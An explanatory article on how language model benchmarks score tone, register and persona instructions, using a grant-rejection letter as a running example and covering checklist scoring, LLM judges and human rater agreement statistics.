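# Tone, register and persona instructions in language model evaluation

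## What do tone, register and persona instructions ask for?

Style instructions tell a language model how its text should sound by specifying a tone, register or persona. Typical examples are "be warm", "sound formal" and "write as a skeptical editor". Users often combine them with requests about content ("explain the refusal") and form ("under 200 words"). Adherence is the degree to which a response does what the instruction asked. No short program can decide whether a letter is warm, although a few lines of code can measure adherence to a word limit.

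Suppose a small foundation has turned down a grant application from a Ms Brandt, and the officer in charge has a plain draft of the letter:

> Dear Ms Brandt, Your application for a grant to record the speech of three fishing villages was not successful. We received 140 applications and funded 12. The panel found the second-year budget unclear. You may apply again in March.

She pastes the draft into a chat assistant and adds "be warm". A decent reply would be this warm letter:

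> Dear Ms Brandt, I'm sorry, but we can't fund your recordings of the three villages this year. We had 140 applications and money for 12, so we had to turn down good projects. The panel couldn't follow your second-year budget. If you want to try again in March, ring me first and we'll go through the figures together.

With "sound formal" she might get the formal letter:

> Dear Ms Brandt, The Committee regrets that it is unable to support your proposal to record the speech of three fishing villages. The Committee received 140 applications and funded 12. The panel found that the budget for the second year was not sufficiently clear. You are welcome to submit a revised application in March.

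If she asks the model to "write as a skeptical editor reviewing the draft", it shouldn't return a letter at all. It should return something like this editor's note:

> She can't fix "unclear" by March. If a figure was missing, I'd name it, and if the sums didn't add up, I'd say so. I also don't see why we mention the 140 applications. It reads as though we're hiding behind the odds. I wouldn't send this until somebody has asked the panel what it meant.

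### Three terms that overlap

Tone is the attitude a text conveys towards its reader or its subject. The warm letter is kind to its reader, Ms Brandt, while the editor's note is impatient with its subject, the draft. *ConInstruct* (2025), a benchmark (a standard test set) built around conflicting instructions, includes requests to convey empathy or urgency, or to stay neutral throughout. A warm tone doesn't make the message positive, though the two are easy to confuse. The warm letter is still a refusal.

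Register is the variety of language suited to a situation. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, follow corpus linguistics in distinguishing it from style in the narrow sense, which means the language habits of a person or group. Linguists describe a register by its situational context, its linguistic features, and how those features serve that context. For example, writing "the Committee" instead of "we" keeps attention off individual members, which suits an institution writing to a stranger.

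Formality is the most obvious register to ask for. *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (2021) reports that formal language has no unified definition, although people can tell it from informal language well enough. Readers tend to see longer texts and texts with passive constructions as more formal, and short words, contractions and abbreviations as informal. The warm letter has four contractions and the formal letter has none.

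A persona is a role the model writes as, with its own voice, stance and knowledge. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, use the word for the traces that personality, age, gender and background leave in people's writing, mostly without their choosing. A model given a persona instruction has to produce such traces deliberately. It also has to adopt the persona's stance as well as its voice. A model writing as a skeptical editor, for example, has to find something worth doubting, and a note that praised the draft in an editor's clipped manner would fail.

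These terms overlap. Troiano and colleagues class formality among the styles that depend on context and also convey an attitude. For instance, speakers become more formal towards someone they consider their social superior. A request for a register therefore also affects tone, and a formal letter has a cool tone even when nobody asked for one. *ConInstruct* includes both "academic" and "sarcastic" in its list of tones. *TwinVoice* (2025), which tests whether models can imitate a particular user, treats sarcasm as part of that user's persona when it recurs in the user's history.

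Benchmark builders therefore classify these instructions differently. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) groups tone, voice, register and persona under "Style". *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also puts tone under "Style", but it puts persona under "Situation", where one example asks the model to be Churchill near the end of the Second World War. The two benchmarks' "Style" scores therefore cover different instructions.

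### What a program can check

Tone, register and persona instructions contrast with programmatically verifiable constraints, which are requirements that code can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark built around such constraints. Its 541 prompts draw on 25 types of instruction, such as a word count, a required keyword, a number of bullet points, a ban on commas, or output in JSON. For each type, a simple deterministic program checks the response and returns true or false.

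If the foundation's officer asks for a letter of fewer than 60 words that includes the word "March", the program counts the words and searches for that string. The formal letter passes at 58 words, and the warm letter fails at 64. Two people running the program get the same answer without having to make a judgment about Ms Brandt.

A strict check can fail a response that follows the instruction. If a prompt requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks can break the string match. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a loose score beside the strict one. The loose check can remove common font marks, the first line (to skip an opening such as "Sure, here it is:") and the last line. It tries every combination of these edits, eight versions in all including the untouched one, and passes the response if any version passes.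 GPT-4, one of the two models they tested in 2023, followed every constraint in 76.9% of prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one. The loose check can also pass a response that breaks the instruction, because deleting a line can bring an overlong response under its word limit.

IFBench, a harder successor to IFEval, has 58 types of constraint, each with its own checking function, so it is still limited to instructions that code can check. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses both benchmarks. IFEval left out tone from the start. Zhou and colleagues name "write with a funny tone" as an instruction whose standard is unclear, and they chose verifiable instructions to avoid that problem.

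Researchers now often call the two sorts hard and soft constraints. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) defines a hard constraint as one that a script can check with a clear yes or no, and a soft constraint as one that needs human judgment, such as emotional tone. *VerIF* (2025) compared code and a language model as checkers and found code more accurate on hard constraints and the model more accurate on soft ones. The distinction is not always clear. Wen and colleagues give the example "Generate 10 titles, each no more than 8 words", where counting is trivial but the program must first identify the titles in the response.

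### Why "be warm" resists the same treatment

A response can follow a style instruction to a greater or lesser degree. The same is true of length instructions, but code can check whether a text has "450 to 500 words" by counting them, and warmth has no unit to count. Adding "I'm sorry" to the plain draft makes it slightly warmer, but the instruction doesn't specify whether slightly is enough. For this or a similar reason, *IFMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for translation instructions, uses a scale from 0 to 5. A translation gets a 5 if its tone is distinct and consistent throughout, a 4 if a word or two feels generic, and a 2 if it has slipped back into a bland default.

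The right answer also depends on who is writing to whom. "Ring me first and we'll go through the figures together" is generous to a first-time applicant but may sound patronizing to a professor who has run large budgets for thirty years. Whether a response meets a word limit doesn't depend on the reader, but a program that judged warmth would need information about who the reader is and what they would find kind.

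The quality belongs to the whole text as well, which is where word-matching goes wrong. Some words do carry style: Troiano and colleagues note that "kindly" and "could you please" are more typical of formal text. They add that many styles are too nuanced to reduce to keywords. *Text Style Transfer* (2024), an overview of research on rewriting text in a new style, likewise says that style extends past the sentence to the discourse, while some tasks in the field assume that each word carries either content or style and never both. Here is a gushing letter that would please a keyword search:

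> Dear Ms Brandt, Warmest thanks for your wonderful application! We truly loved hearing from you. Sadly, it was not successful. We received 140 applications and funded 12. The panel found the second-year budget unclear. Please know how deeply we care! You may apply again in March.

This version is the plain draft with warm words added, and most people who had just lost a grant would find it worse than the plain draft. The kindest line in the warm letter is the offer to go through the figures, which contains no emotional words. Readers take the offer as warmth, even though it could be classed as content rather than tone, so any measure that excluded it would miss much of what makes the letter effective.

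Finally, a model can comply in many ways. A warm letter could open with the budget problem, run to two lines or a page, skip the apology, or risk a joke. Texts under 60 words also vary widely, but they share a property that a program can compute, and nobody has found such a property for warm letters. The loose check in IFEval handles variation by listing eight versions of a response, but no list could cover every way to be warm.

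Code can still check parts of a style instruction. *PersonaFactory* (2026), a system that rewrites user prompts in the voices of synthetic personas, checks emoji, capital letters and punctuation against each persona's profile. For example, a rewrite for a persona who types in lower case passes if at least 70% of the text is lower case. The rewrites scored 92.2 on emoji, 69.9 on punctuation and 54.4 on capitals, so even these surface features are not trivial for models. None of these rules tests whether an editor sounds skeptical. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) adds identical checkable constraints to prompts with and without a persona and scores those constraints with IFEval's code. It scores the model's behavior separately, using a rubric (a written scoring guide).

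### Who judges, and how to tell whether the judges agree

Three kinds of assessor check what code can't. A rater is a human who reads and scores responses. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare responses. A proxy scorer is an automatic measure, such as a sentiment classifier, a formality scorer or a word list, of something correlated with the requested style.

Researchers usually treat the human verdict as the gold label and check the automatic assessor against it. Agreement among the human raters sets a practical limit, or human ceiling, on how well the assessor can be expected to match that label. The results of both comparisons depend considerably on the statistic used.

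**Percentage agreement** is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two raters read 100 letters and judge whether each one is warm. If both say yes to 85, both say no to 5, and they disagree on the other 10, their agreement is 90%.

That sounds strong, but each rater said yes 90 times out of 100, and two people who say yes that often will agree a lot by luck. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

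$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Chance agreement here is 0.9 × 0.9 for two yeses plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two noes, or 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the letters were evenly mixed instead, with 45 joint yeses, 45 joint noes and the same 10 splits, agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.80.

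The gap between percentage agreement and kappa appears in real data. Two annotators for Wen and colleagues at first agreed on 92% of their verdicts, with a kappa of 0.67. In a later check of the annotators against the final labels, agreement was 95% and kappa 0.87. The agreement rates differ by only three percentage points, but the kappas differ by 0.20. These figures pool every kind of constraint, so they don't measure how well people agree about tone. Lee and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic for more than two raters, of 0.88 for three annotators.

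**Correlation** suits scores on a scale. It measures whether two assessors' scores rise and fall together, and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a rater scores four letters 1, 2, 3 and 4 for warmth, and an LLM judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, even though the two disagree on every score. The judge can rank the letters, but it is unreliable for deciding which ones reach a pass mark because it scores each letter one point higher than the rater does.

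When only the ranking matters, researchers often use Kendall's correlation, which compares the responses in pairs. Four letters make six pairs. If the judge puts five pairs in the same order as the rater and reverses one, the correlation is (5 − 1) / 6, about 0.67. Wen and colleagues use a variant of it to score how well judges rank several responses to one instruction.

**F1** is for finding something rare. Say 10 letters in 100 fail to be warm, and the aim is to catch them. A judge flags 8 letters, 4 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 4/8 or 0.50. Its recall, the share of failures it caught, is 4/10 or 0.40. F1 combines the two as

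$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which comes to about 0.44. The same judge's plain accuracy is 90%, because it made 4 false flags and missed 6 failures. So is the accuracy of a judge that calls every letter warm without reading it, and that judge catches no failures, so its F1 for them is 0.

Current models satisfy most of what a prompt asks, so failures are usually rare. In the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, human annotators marked 555 of the 653 constraints as met, 33 as partly met and 65 as unmet. A judge that always answered "yes" would be 85.0% accurate. The most accurate LLM judge they tested reached 85.8%, and several scored below 85%. They also report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The always-yes judge would get about 0.31 on this measure, and their best judge got 0.64.

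## How do benchmarks score such instructions?

To score a style instruction, a benchmark has a rater or an LLM judge read each response and answer a yes/no question, choose from labels that include a middle value, rate the response on a scale, or compare it with other responses. The table shows how one rater might judge the warmth of four letters to Ms Brandt in each of these formats. The second letter is the plain draft with "I'm sorry" added at the start.

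| Letter | Yes/no | Yes/partial/no | Scale of 1 to 5 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm letter | yes | yes | 5 | 1 |
| Draft with "I'm sorry" | no | partial | 3 | 2 |
| Formal letter | no | no | 2 | 3 |
| Gushing letter | no | no | 1 | 4 |

### What each format loses

A yes/no question, or checklist item, doesn't record how warm a letter is. In the table, "no" covers a partly warm letter, a cool one and an embarrassing one. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 500 instructions, requires assessors to answer "no" after even a minor deviation. That works for a rule such as "each review is one sentence long", which a single two-sentence review breaks. It is harder to apply to warmth, because a strict assessor could fail a warm letter over one sentence that isn't warm on its own, such as "The panel couldn't follow your second-year budget".

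Lee and colleagues' benchmark adds a "partial" label, which gives the apologetic draft some credit. But the label doesn't show what is missing. A letter that is lukewarm throughout could get it, and so could one that is kind until a brusque last line. The success rate also depends on how partly met constraints are counted. It is 85% if they count as failures and 90% if they count as successes.

An anchored rating scale describes what its numbers mean. Qin and colleagues tried one that rates the whole response from 1 to 5. A 4 is mostly accurate and complete but may omit minor details, while a 3 lacks critical details or contains inaccuracies. If the officer asked for warmth and got the formal letter, a rater could give it a 4 or a 3, depending on whether they consider tone a minor detail or a critical one. The number alone wouldn't show whether the fault was the tone or a missing date.

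Qin and colleagues also tested whether experts agree more when they use checklists. Three experts assessed five models' responses to 50 instructions, first with the scale and then with a yes/no checklist. For each pair of responses, the researchers worked out which one each expert had scored higher, or whether the two tied. Agreement on these outcomes, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.284 with the scale and 0.532 with the checklist. Some of the gap may come from the fixed order, because the experts had already read every response when they reached the checklist. The figures cover all kinds of instruction, so they don't show that checklists help with tone in particular.

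In a pairwise comparison, the assessor picks the better of two responses. The apologetic draft beats the formal letter for warmth, although the rater in the table would call neither warm. A win therefore does not show whether the winner followed the instruction.

Ties are ambiguous too, because a tie can mean that the two responses are equally good or that the judge was inconsistent. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares two training methods on the prompts of IFBench, and its ties include cases where the verdict changed with the order of the responses. One method had 1,065 wins, 213 ties and 222 losses, a win rate of 78.1% if each tie counts as half a win.

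Ranking extends the comparison to several responses but doesn't record how much better one is than the next. The warm letter is much better than the apologetic draft, which is only slightly better than the formal letter, but the ranking shows only first, second and third.

### Breaking an instruction into a checklist

Most requests combine tone with other requirements. Suppose the officer asks for a letter to Ms Brandt that gives the number of applications, explains the problem with the budget, invites her to apply again in March, and is warm. Benchmark builders decompose such an instruction into separate items:

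1. Is the text a letter to Ms Brandt?
2. Does it say how many applications the foundation received and funded?
3. Does it say that the second-year budget was unclear?
4. Does it tell her that she can apply again in March?
5. Is it warm?

The formal letter gets a "yes" on the first four items and a "no" on the last, so it scores 4 out of 5, or 80%. The plain draft gets the same score, as would a model that ignored the officer's request and returned her own text.

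Qin and colleagues call this kind of score the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, or DRFR. If instruction $i$ has $m_i$ requirements, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 when the response meets requirement $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

The formula pools the requirements of all instructions, so an instruction with a long checklist counts for more than one with a short checklist. Suppose a second user asks only for a warmer paragraph, and the model fails. The model's DRFR over both requests is 4/6, or 67%, while the average of the two separate scores, 80% and 0%, is 40%. A request purely about tone has little weight if its checklist has only one item.

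The score also depends on how many checklist questions cover each quality. Item 5 could become three separate questions about whether the letter speaks to Ms Brandt personally, offers help and avoids official phrasing. The same formal letter would fail all three, and its score would drop from 80% to 57%.

One remedy is to count a response as successful only if it meets every item on its checklist, as *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) does. The formal letter then correctly fails, but so does a warm letter that omits the word "March", and the score doesn't distinguish between them. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* reports both the share of responses that meet every item and the share of items met, which preserves more information.

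Another remedy is to weight the items. In *TOWER*, Ziems, Zhang and Jiang (2024) object that DRFR treats all requirements as equally important. A language model arranges the items in a tree, and each item's weight is 1 divided by its level. In their example, "Is the generated text a letter?" is at the top, and the question of whether the letter is warm and supportive is below it.

These weights match people's priorities well. Four students ranked the items of each instruction by importance, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.74 with one another. The students' rankings had a correlation of 0.72 with the tree's weights and −0.02 with DRFR's equal weights. When Ziems and colleagues selected the responses on which the two metrics differed most, annotators agreed with the tree's scores 68% of the time.

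For the officer, however, the tree makes things slightly worse. If item 1 is at the top with a weight of 1 and the other four are below it with a weight of ½ each, the formal letter earns 2.5 of 3 points, or 83%. Putting "is it a letter" first makes sense when a model might write a poem, but the officer already had a letter and wanted the model's help with the tone.

### How the benchmarks developed

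FollowBench (2024) has a separate category for style constraints, alongside content, situation, format and example. As Xu, Chen and colleagues describe in *COMPLEXIF* (2026), FollowBench adds constraints to an instruction one level at a time, and an LLM judge checks whether the response meets them. This can show how many constraints a model handles before it starts to miss some.

InFoBench, from the same year, has 2,250 yes/no items in five categories: content, linguistic, style, format and number. One expert wrote each instruction and its items, and a second had to agree that they were clear. The style category covers tone, such as "respectful tone", and intended audience. Requests for "Victorian English" or "technical jargon" are in the linguistic category, although both specify a register. An item can have up to three labels, so some register items may count towards both categories.

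ComplexBench (2024) combines constraints through structures such as chains and selections. "Be warm if she is a first-time applicant, and formal otherwise" would be a selection, and the model has to choose the right tone before adopting it. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) count 19 types of constraint in ComplexBench, in four groups. People wrote ComplexBench's checklists, and an LLM judge checks the items.

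*WildIFEval* (2025) is much larger, with about 12,000 prompts. According to He and colleagues, people wrote the prompts but the checklists are synthetic. Synthetic checklists save a lot of work at that scale, but the generated item determines what the judge looks for when a user asks for warmth. *XIFBench* (2025), for example, uses GPT-4o to extract yes/no questions from each instruction and sort them into categories, and two annotators check a 10% sample.

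AdvancedIF returned to human authors, with the same person writing each prompt and its checklist of up to 20 items. The items should therefore reflect what that person meant by a word like "warm". Single-turn prompts contain at least six instructions each, with tone mixed in among format, length, spelling and other requirements. OpenAI's o3-mini judges each item separately. He et al. kept only prompts on which a model had failed, and GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, met every checklist item on 77.9% of them.

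AdvancedIF has no separate score for style, so that figure doesn't show how well GPT-5 handles tone. The benchmark groups its results by whether the instruction appears in a single request, earlier in the conversation, or in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for a chat assistant.

ComplexIF, the benchmark of Xu and colleagues, separates instructions by how an evaluator can check them. In one part, which has 1,245 tasks, programs check format constraints from IFBench. The other has 1,471 tasks with 10,003 checklist items, modeled on AdvancedIF, for what the researchers call semantic instructions, such as a tone, a persona or an audience. Code decides 2,044 of these items, including whether a response contains an emoji. For the rest, Xu and colleagues average the verdicts of three LLM judges. A typical style item reads "Does the response maintain a playful, energetic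 tone while remaining professional?", which combines two competing qualities in one yes/no answer.

Other benchmarks also differ in how they classify tone. *AGENTIF* (2025) puts it under "semantic" constraints, along with completeness and keyword inclusion, so a high "semantic" score could come from keywords rather than tone. *EIFBENCH* (2025) lists tone under both content and style. *SEIF* (2026) has a type for tone and emotion, but its semantic type also includes tone.

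### Dividing the work between code and a judge

Purpura and colleagues built MOSAIC, a benchmark that applies both kinds of check to the same response. Each of its 4,000 prompts is a request for a short business text, such as a marketing email or an internal memo, with between 1 and 20 constraints from a pool of 21. The tone constraint specifies one of four tones: "empathetic and apologetic", "formal and authoritative", "enthusiastic and inspiring", or "neutral and objective".

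Code checks the formatting, lexical and syntactic constraints. It counts paragraphs, searches for required and forbidden keywords, tests whether lines begin with a dash, and measures sentence length. It also computes the Flesch Reading Ease score, a standard measure of how easy a text is to read. Each check returns a value between 0 and 1. For example, a list in which 7 of 10 lines begin with a dash gets 0.7.

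In MOSAIC, GPT-4o-mini judges the semantic and the business or legal constraints one at a time. For tone, it reads the text and rates its agreement with the statement that the passage maintains a single, consistent tone of the requested kind, from 0 ("completely disagree") through 5 ("neutral") to 10 ("completely agree"). Lexical and judged constraints are not strictly separate, since MOSAIC lists "use positive language" as a lexical constraint but also has a judge's rubric for it.

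Finally, Purpura and colleagues convert every result to a pass or fail at the midpoint of its scale, so a judge's score of 5 out of 10 is a pass. If the officer asked for an "empathetic and apologetic" letter and the judge was neutral about whether the formal letter qualified, it would pass. The same cutoff makes the code lenient, since a list passes if half its lines begin with a dash.

### What models score on style

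All six models in Qin and colleagues' 2024 results did best on content and style constraints and worst on number and linguistic constraints. Newer benchmarks show a similar pattern. The next table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the seven models that Purpura and colleagues tested in November 2025. These ranged from small open models to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| MOSAIC constraint | Checked by | Lowest | Highest |
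|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the given tone | judge | 99.24% | 99.95% |
| Avoid unsupported superlatives | judge | 66.01% | 78.60% |
| Keep sentences to 25 words | code | 99.58% | 99.95% |
| Flesch Reading Ease of 70 to 80 | code | 41.74% | 80.53% |
| Organize the body in dash lists | code | 6.99% | 98.64% |

ComplexIF tests newer models but doesn't report a separate score for tone. On average, its 14 models met 90.6% of the checklist items in the semantic part and 37.5% of the format constraints. Semantic tasks have 6.8 items on average, so even occasional misses left the models meeting the full checklist on only 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semantic part, but it also generated the tasks and was one of the three judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on format, meeting every constraint in 48.4% of tasks.

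These numbers may not mean that models are better at tone than at formatting, because the tasks aren't equally hard. One format constraint in ComplexIF requires the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next, and another requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. An ordinary request for a professional tone is much easier to meet. The semantic part also contains easy items unrelated to tone, such as whether the response suggests a hashtag.

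Lenient scoring is the other possible explanation for the gap between semantic and format items. In ComplexIF, identical responses passed an average of 68.1% of semantic tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. That difference is large when comparing scores from two papers, but too small to account for the gap. Comparing judges also can't reveal leniency that they all share.

MOSAIC's judge was stricter about unsupported superlatives, for which it failed between a fifth and a third of the responses with the same cut at the midpoint. A judge can spot the word "best" without a source, but a letter that is slightly too cool may contain no phrase the judge could quote as the fault. InFoBench's strict rule has the same weakness. It applies equally to numbers and style, but can be harsher on numbers because one word over a limit is easier to catch than a small lapse in warmth.

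The tone scores in MOSAIC are also too close together to separate the models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got 99.90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 99.24%. Both may be almost perfect at keeping to one of four broad tones, or they may only be avoiding an obviously wrong tone, since a threshold that lets "neutral" pass would produce similar scores either way. The second reading seems safer. The results are decent evidence that models seldom answer a request for an apologetic email with a cheerful one, but weak evidence that a model can tell the warm letter from the draft with "I'm sorry" in front.

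Some instructions also describe what the model would do anyway. A marketing email is likely to sound enthusiastic without any instruction, so a pass for "enthusiastic and inspiring" is weak evidence that the model followed the instruction. An "empathetic and apologetic" marketing email is a better test. To measure the instruction's effect, an evaluator could have the model write the same emails without it and give them to the same judge. If 95% of those passed as enthusiastic, only four percentage points of a 99% score would be due to the instruction.

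## How far do human raters agree?

Estimates of how far people agree about style range from moderate to almost perfect. Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*, had pairs of raters score how well rewritten sentences fit a formal or informal style, and the two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.52. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, asked people which of two responses better suited a user's preferred tone, and two people gave the same answer about 98% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a correlation and the other is a percentage.

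### Scoring formality and choosing a tone

Lai and colleagues studied formality transfer, which means rewriting an informal sentence as a formal one or the reverse. One of their examples turns "i like this screen, it's just the right size" into "I like this screen, it is just the right size". For the ratings, they took 80 sentences about family and relationships, 40 for each direction, and collected rewrites from eight existing systems, 640 in all.

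Eight highly proficient English speakers rated the rewrites, with two assigned to each quarter of the material. They gave every rewrite three scores from 0 to 100, for how well it fit the target style, whether it kept the content, and whether a native speaker could have written it. The guidelines included sample scores, but the researchers reminded the raters that many other answers could be correct.

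The correlation between two raters was 0.86 for content, 0.66 for fluency and 0.52 for style. Style had the lowest agreement in all four pairs of raters, with correlations ranging from 0.45 to 0.68.

Itzhak and colleagues studied "vibe-testing", in which people try a model on their own prompts and judge the responses by their own criteria. They built an automatic version for coding assistants, where LLM judges compare two responses from the viewpoint of a particular user. To check those judges, they asked six graduate students to make the same kind of comparison.

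Each student read a description of the user, a coding prompt and two responses from unnamed models. The user was either a beginner who wanted detailed explanations or an advanced developer who wanted short, technical answers. For each of seven qualities, the student chose one response or declared a tie. Students were told to ignore correctness and decide which response served that user better.

The study had 32 comparisons, and each student did 12. Twenty-four of the comparisons used original prompts from coding benchmarks, and the other eight used personalized prompts, which added the user's own context and requests. The table shows the average agreement for tone and four of the other qualities, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

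| Quality | Prompts | Two students | Student and LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and style fit | original | 97.8% (0.94) | 88.0% (0.75) |
| Fit with the user's workflow | original | 55.7% (0.29) | 52.0% (0.20) |
| Clarity | original | 48.7% (0.20) | 56.6% (0.30) |
| Mental effort required | original | 42.9% (0.01) | 54.7% (0.27) |
| Awareness of context | original | 42.8% (0.19) | 47.6% (0.24) |
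| Tone and style fit | personalized | 23.3% (−0.10) | 47.2% (0.12) |

On original prompts, raters agreed more about tone than about any of the other six qualities. On personalized prompts, two students agreed about tone less often than they would have by picking among the three options at random. Itzhak and colleagues call the personalized results inconclusive.

### Why the results differ so much

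The 97.8% average comes from very few judgments. Six students form 15 pairs, and on the original prompts those pairs had only 35 judgments in common. The average and its standard deviation of 8.6 points match a case where fourteen pairs agreed on everything and one pair disagreed on one of three comparisons. If two more pairs had each disagreed on one of three, the average would have been 93%. Agreement was clearly high, but the study is too small to distinguish 98% agreement from 90%.

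The comparisons were also easier than average. Itzhak and colleagues started with 1,196 candidates and kept 667, dropping those with very long responses and those where the LLM judges didn't sufficiently agree on an overall winner. The models they compared also differed noticeably in manner. In the main experiment, LLM judges preferred GPT-5.1 to the older GPT-4o in 9% of comparisons for the beginner and 88% for the advanced developer. The rewrites that Lai and colleagues used were probably harder to tell apart, because the systems tended to copy from the original sentence. A rater has little basis for scoring a sentence when the only changes are an added capital letter and a removed contraction.

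Choosing between two texts may also be easier than scoring one, because raters can rank the texts without deciding what a formality score of 70 out of 100 means. But the students also made choices about clarity and agreed on fewer than half of them, so the format alone isn't enough to produce high agreement.

The user descriptions probably helped more with tone than with clarity. A student who knows that an advanced developer wants short answers can often judge tone by noticing which response reads like a tutorial. The formality raters had guidelines but no particular reader in mind.

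Agreement about tone fell sharply on the personalized prompts, even though the students and format were the same and the prompts came with user descriptions and a similar filter. This suggests that even these conditions aren't enough to ensure agreement. Responses to these prompts tended to be longer, and several students said in interviews that they skimmed long responses and relied on rules of thumb. With only 24 shared judgments, chance may also have played a part.

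The most likely explanation is that people agree about tone when the difference is easy to see and they know whose taste to apply. For an instruction like "be warm", where several competent letters differ slightly and nobody has described Ms Brandt, the correlation of 0.52 is probably the better guide to how far raters will agree.

Part of the gap between style and content in Lai and colleagues' study may come from the sentences being rated rather than from anything special about style. Three of the eight systems scored far below the others on content, which gave raters some easy contrasts, and a wide range of quality tends to raise a correlation.

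### Thresholds, meanings and backgrounds

Raters can see the same differences and still give different verdicts because they have different thresholds. Suppose two raters put the four letters to Ms Brandt in the same order: the warm letter, the draft with "I'm sorry", the formal letter and the gushing letter. If one passes only the warm letter and the other also passes the draft with "I'm sorry", they agree on three of the four verdicts and their kappa is only 0.50, even though they agree about which letter is warmer.

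Raters also vary in how large a difference they need to see before they name a winner rather than declare a tie. In Itzhak and colleagues' study, two students agreed 54.5% of the time across all seven qualities on the original prompts. Agreement rose to 78.9% when the researchers left out judgments where either student had declared a tie.

Different thresholds among raters are a weaker explanation for the 0.52 correlation, because a constant gap between two raters' scores doesn't lower it. Lai and colleagues' raters must have disagreed about which rewrites fit the style better, or applied their own standards inconsistently.

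Some disagreements of that kind arise because "warm" can mean kind, cheerful or intimate. A rater who takes it as kind will prefer the offer to go through the budget figures, while one who takes it as cheerful may prefer the gushing letter with its exclamation marks. A rater who takes it as intimate might find both too distant, or mark the letter down as too familiar for a foundation writing to a stranger.

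*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar ambiguity in emotional support. The study scored almost 9,000 model responses to people who were upset or wanted advice, rating comfort separately from agreement with the person's version of events. The two were nearly unrelated (a correlation of 0.04), so a response can be very comforting without taking the person's side. Raters who expect a warm reply to do both will score such a response differently from raters who expect only comfort. The study also recorded whether each behavior was present separately from how strong it was, which helps distinguish a rater who missed the behavior from one who judged its strength differently.

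It is also easier to tell whether a reader likes a text's style than to tell which part of the style they mean. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), human coders read people's reasons for their judgments of literary style and labeled which quality each reason was about. The coders agreed almost perfectly on whether a reason was favorable, but their kappa was only 0.34 for voice and naturalness and 0.27 for novelty.

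Raters' backgrounds also affect their ratings. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected 25,042 politeness ratings of 3,718 emails from 506 people recruited to match the US population by sex, age and race. Some were original Enron emails, and others were versions that people had tried to make more polite. Raters imagined receiving each email from a colleague and scored its politeness from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic interpreted like kappa, was 0.43.

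Pei and Jurgens then estimated how much each characteristic changed the score that a person gave to the same email:

| Group | Compared with | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Older age groups | ages 18 to 25 | +0.08 to +0.31 |
| Black raters | Asian raters | +0.19 |
| White raters | Asian raters | +0.06 |
| College graduates | high school graduates | −0.15 |
| Women | men | −0.04 |

Each difference is small, but if the effects simply add up, a Black rater in their early fifties with a high school education would score an email 0.64 points higher than an Asian rater aged 18 to 25 with a college degree. By comparison, the polite rewrites averaged 0.8 points higher than the originals (3.6 versus 2.8), so a change of raters could hide much of that improvement.

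Still, demographic differences of this size can't explain most of the disagreement behind an alpha of 0.43. People of the same age, race and education must often disagree too.

The sample represents only the United States, so it doesn't measure how ratings differ between countries. Pei and Jurgens cite Srinivasan and Choi (2022), who found that agreement about politeness depends on whether the raters are native speakers. This is a reason to be cautious about any agreement figure from a single country or language group, including those in this section.

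### Whose judgment counts?

The person who writes an instruction such as "be warm" is best placed to know what they meant by it. Since adherence concerns what the instruction asked for, the writer's reading should set the standard. AdvancedIF (He et al.) follows this principle by having the person who writes each prompt also write its checklist.

But users' ratings depend on more than the response. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six GPT or Claude models. Each participant first saw a page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. Participants then generated an image, wrote a message to an employer and made up funny acronyms.

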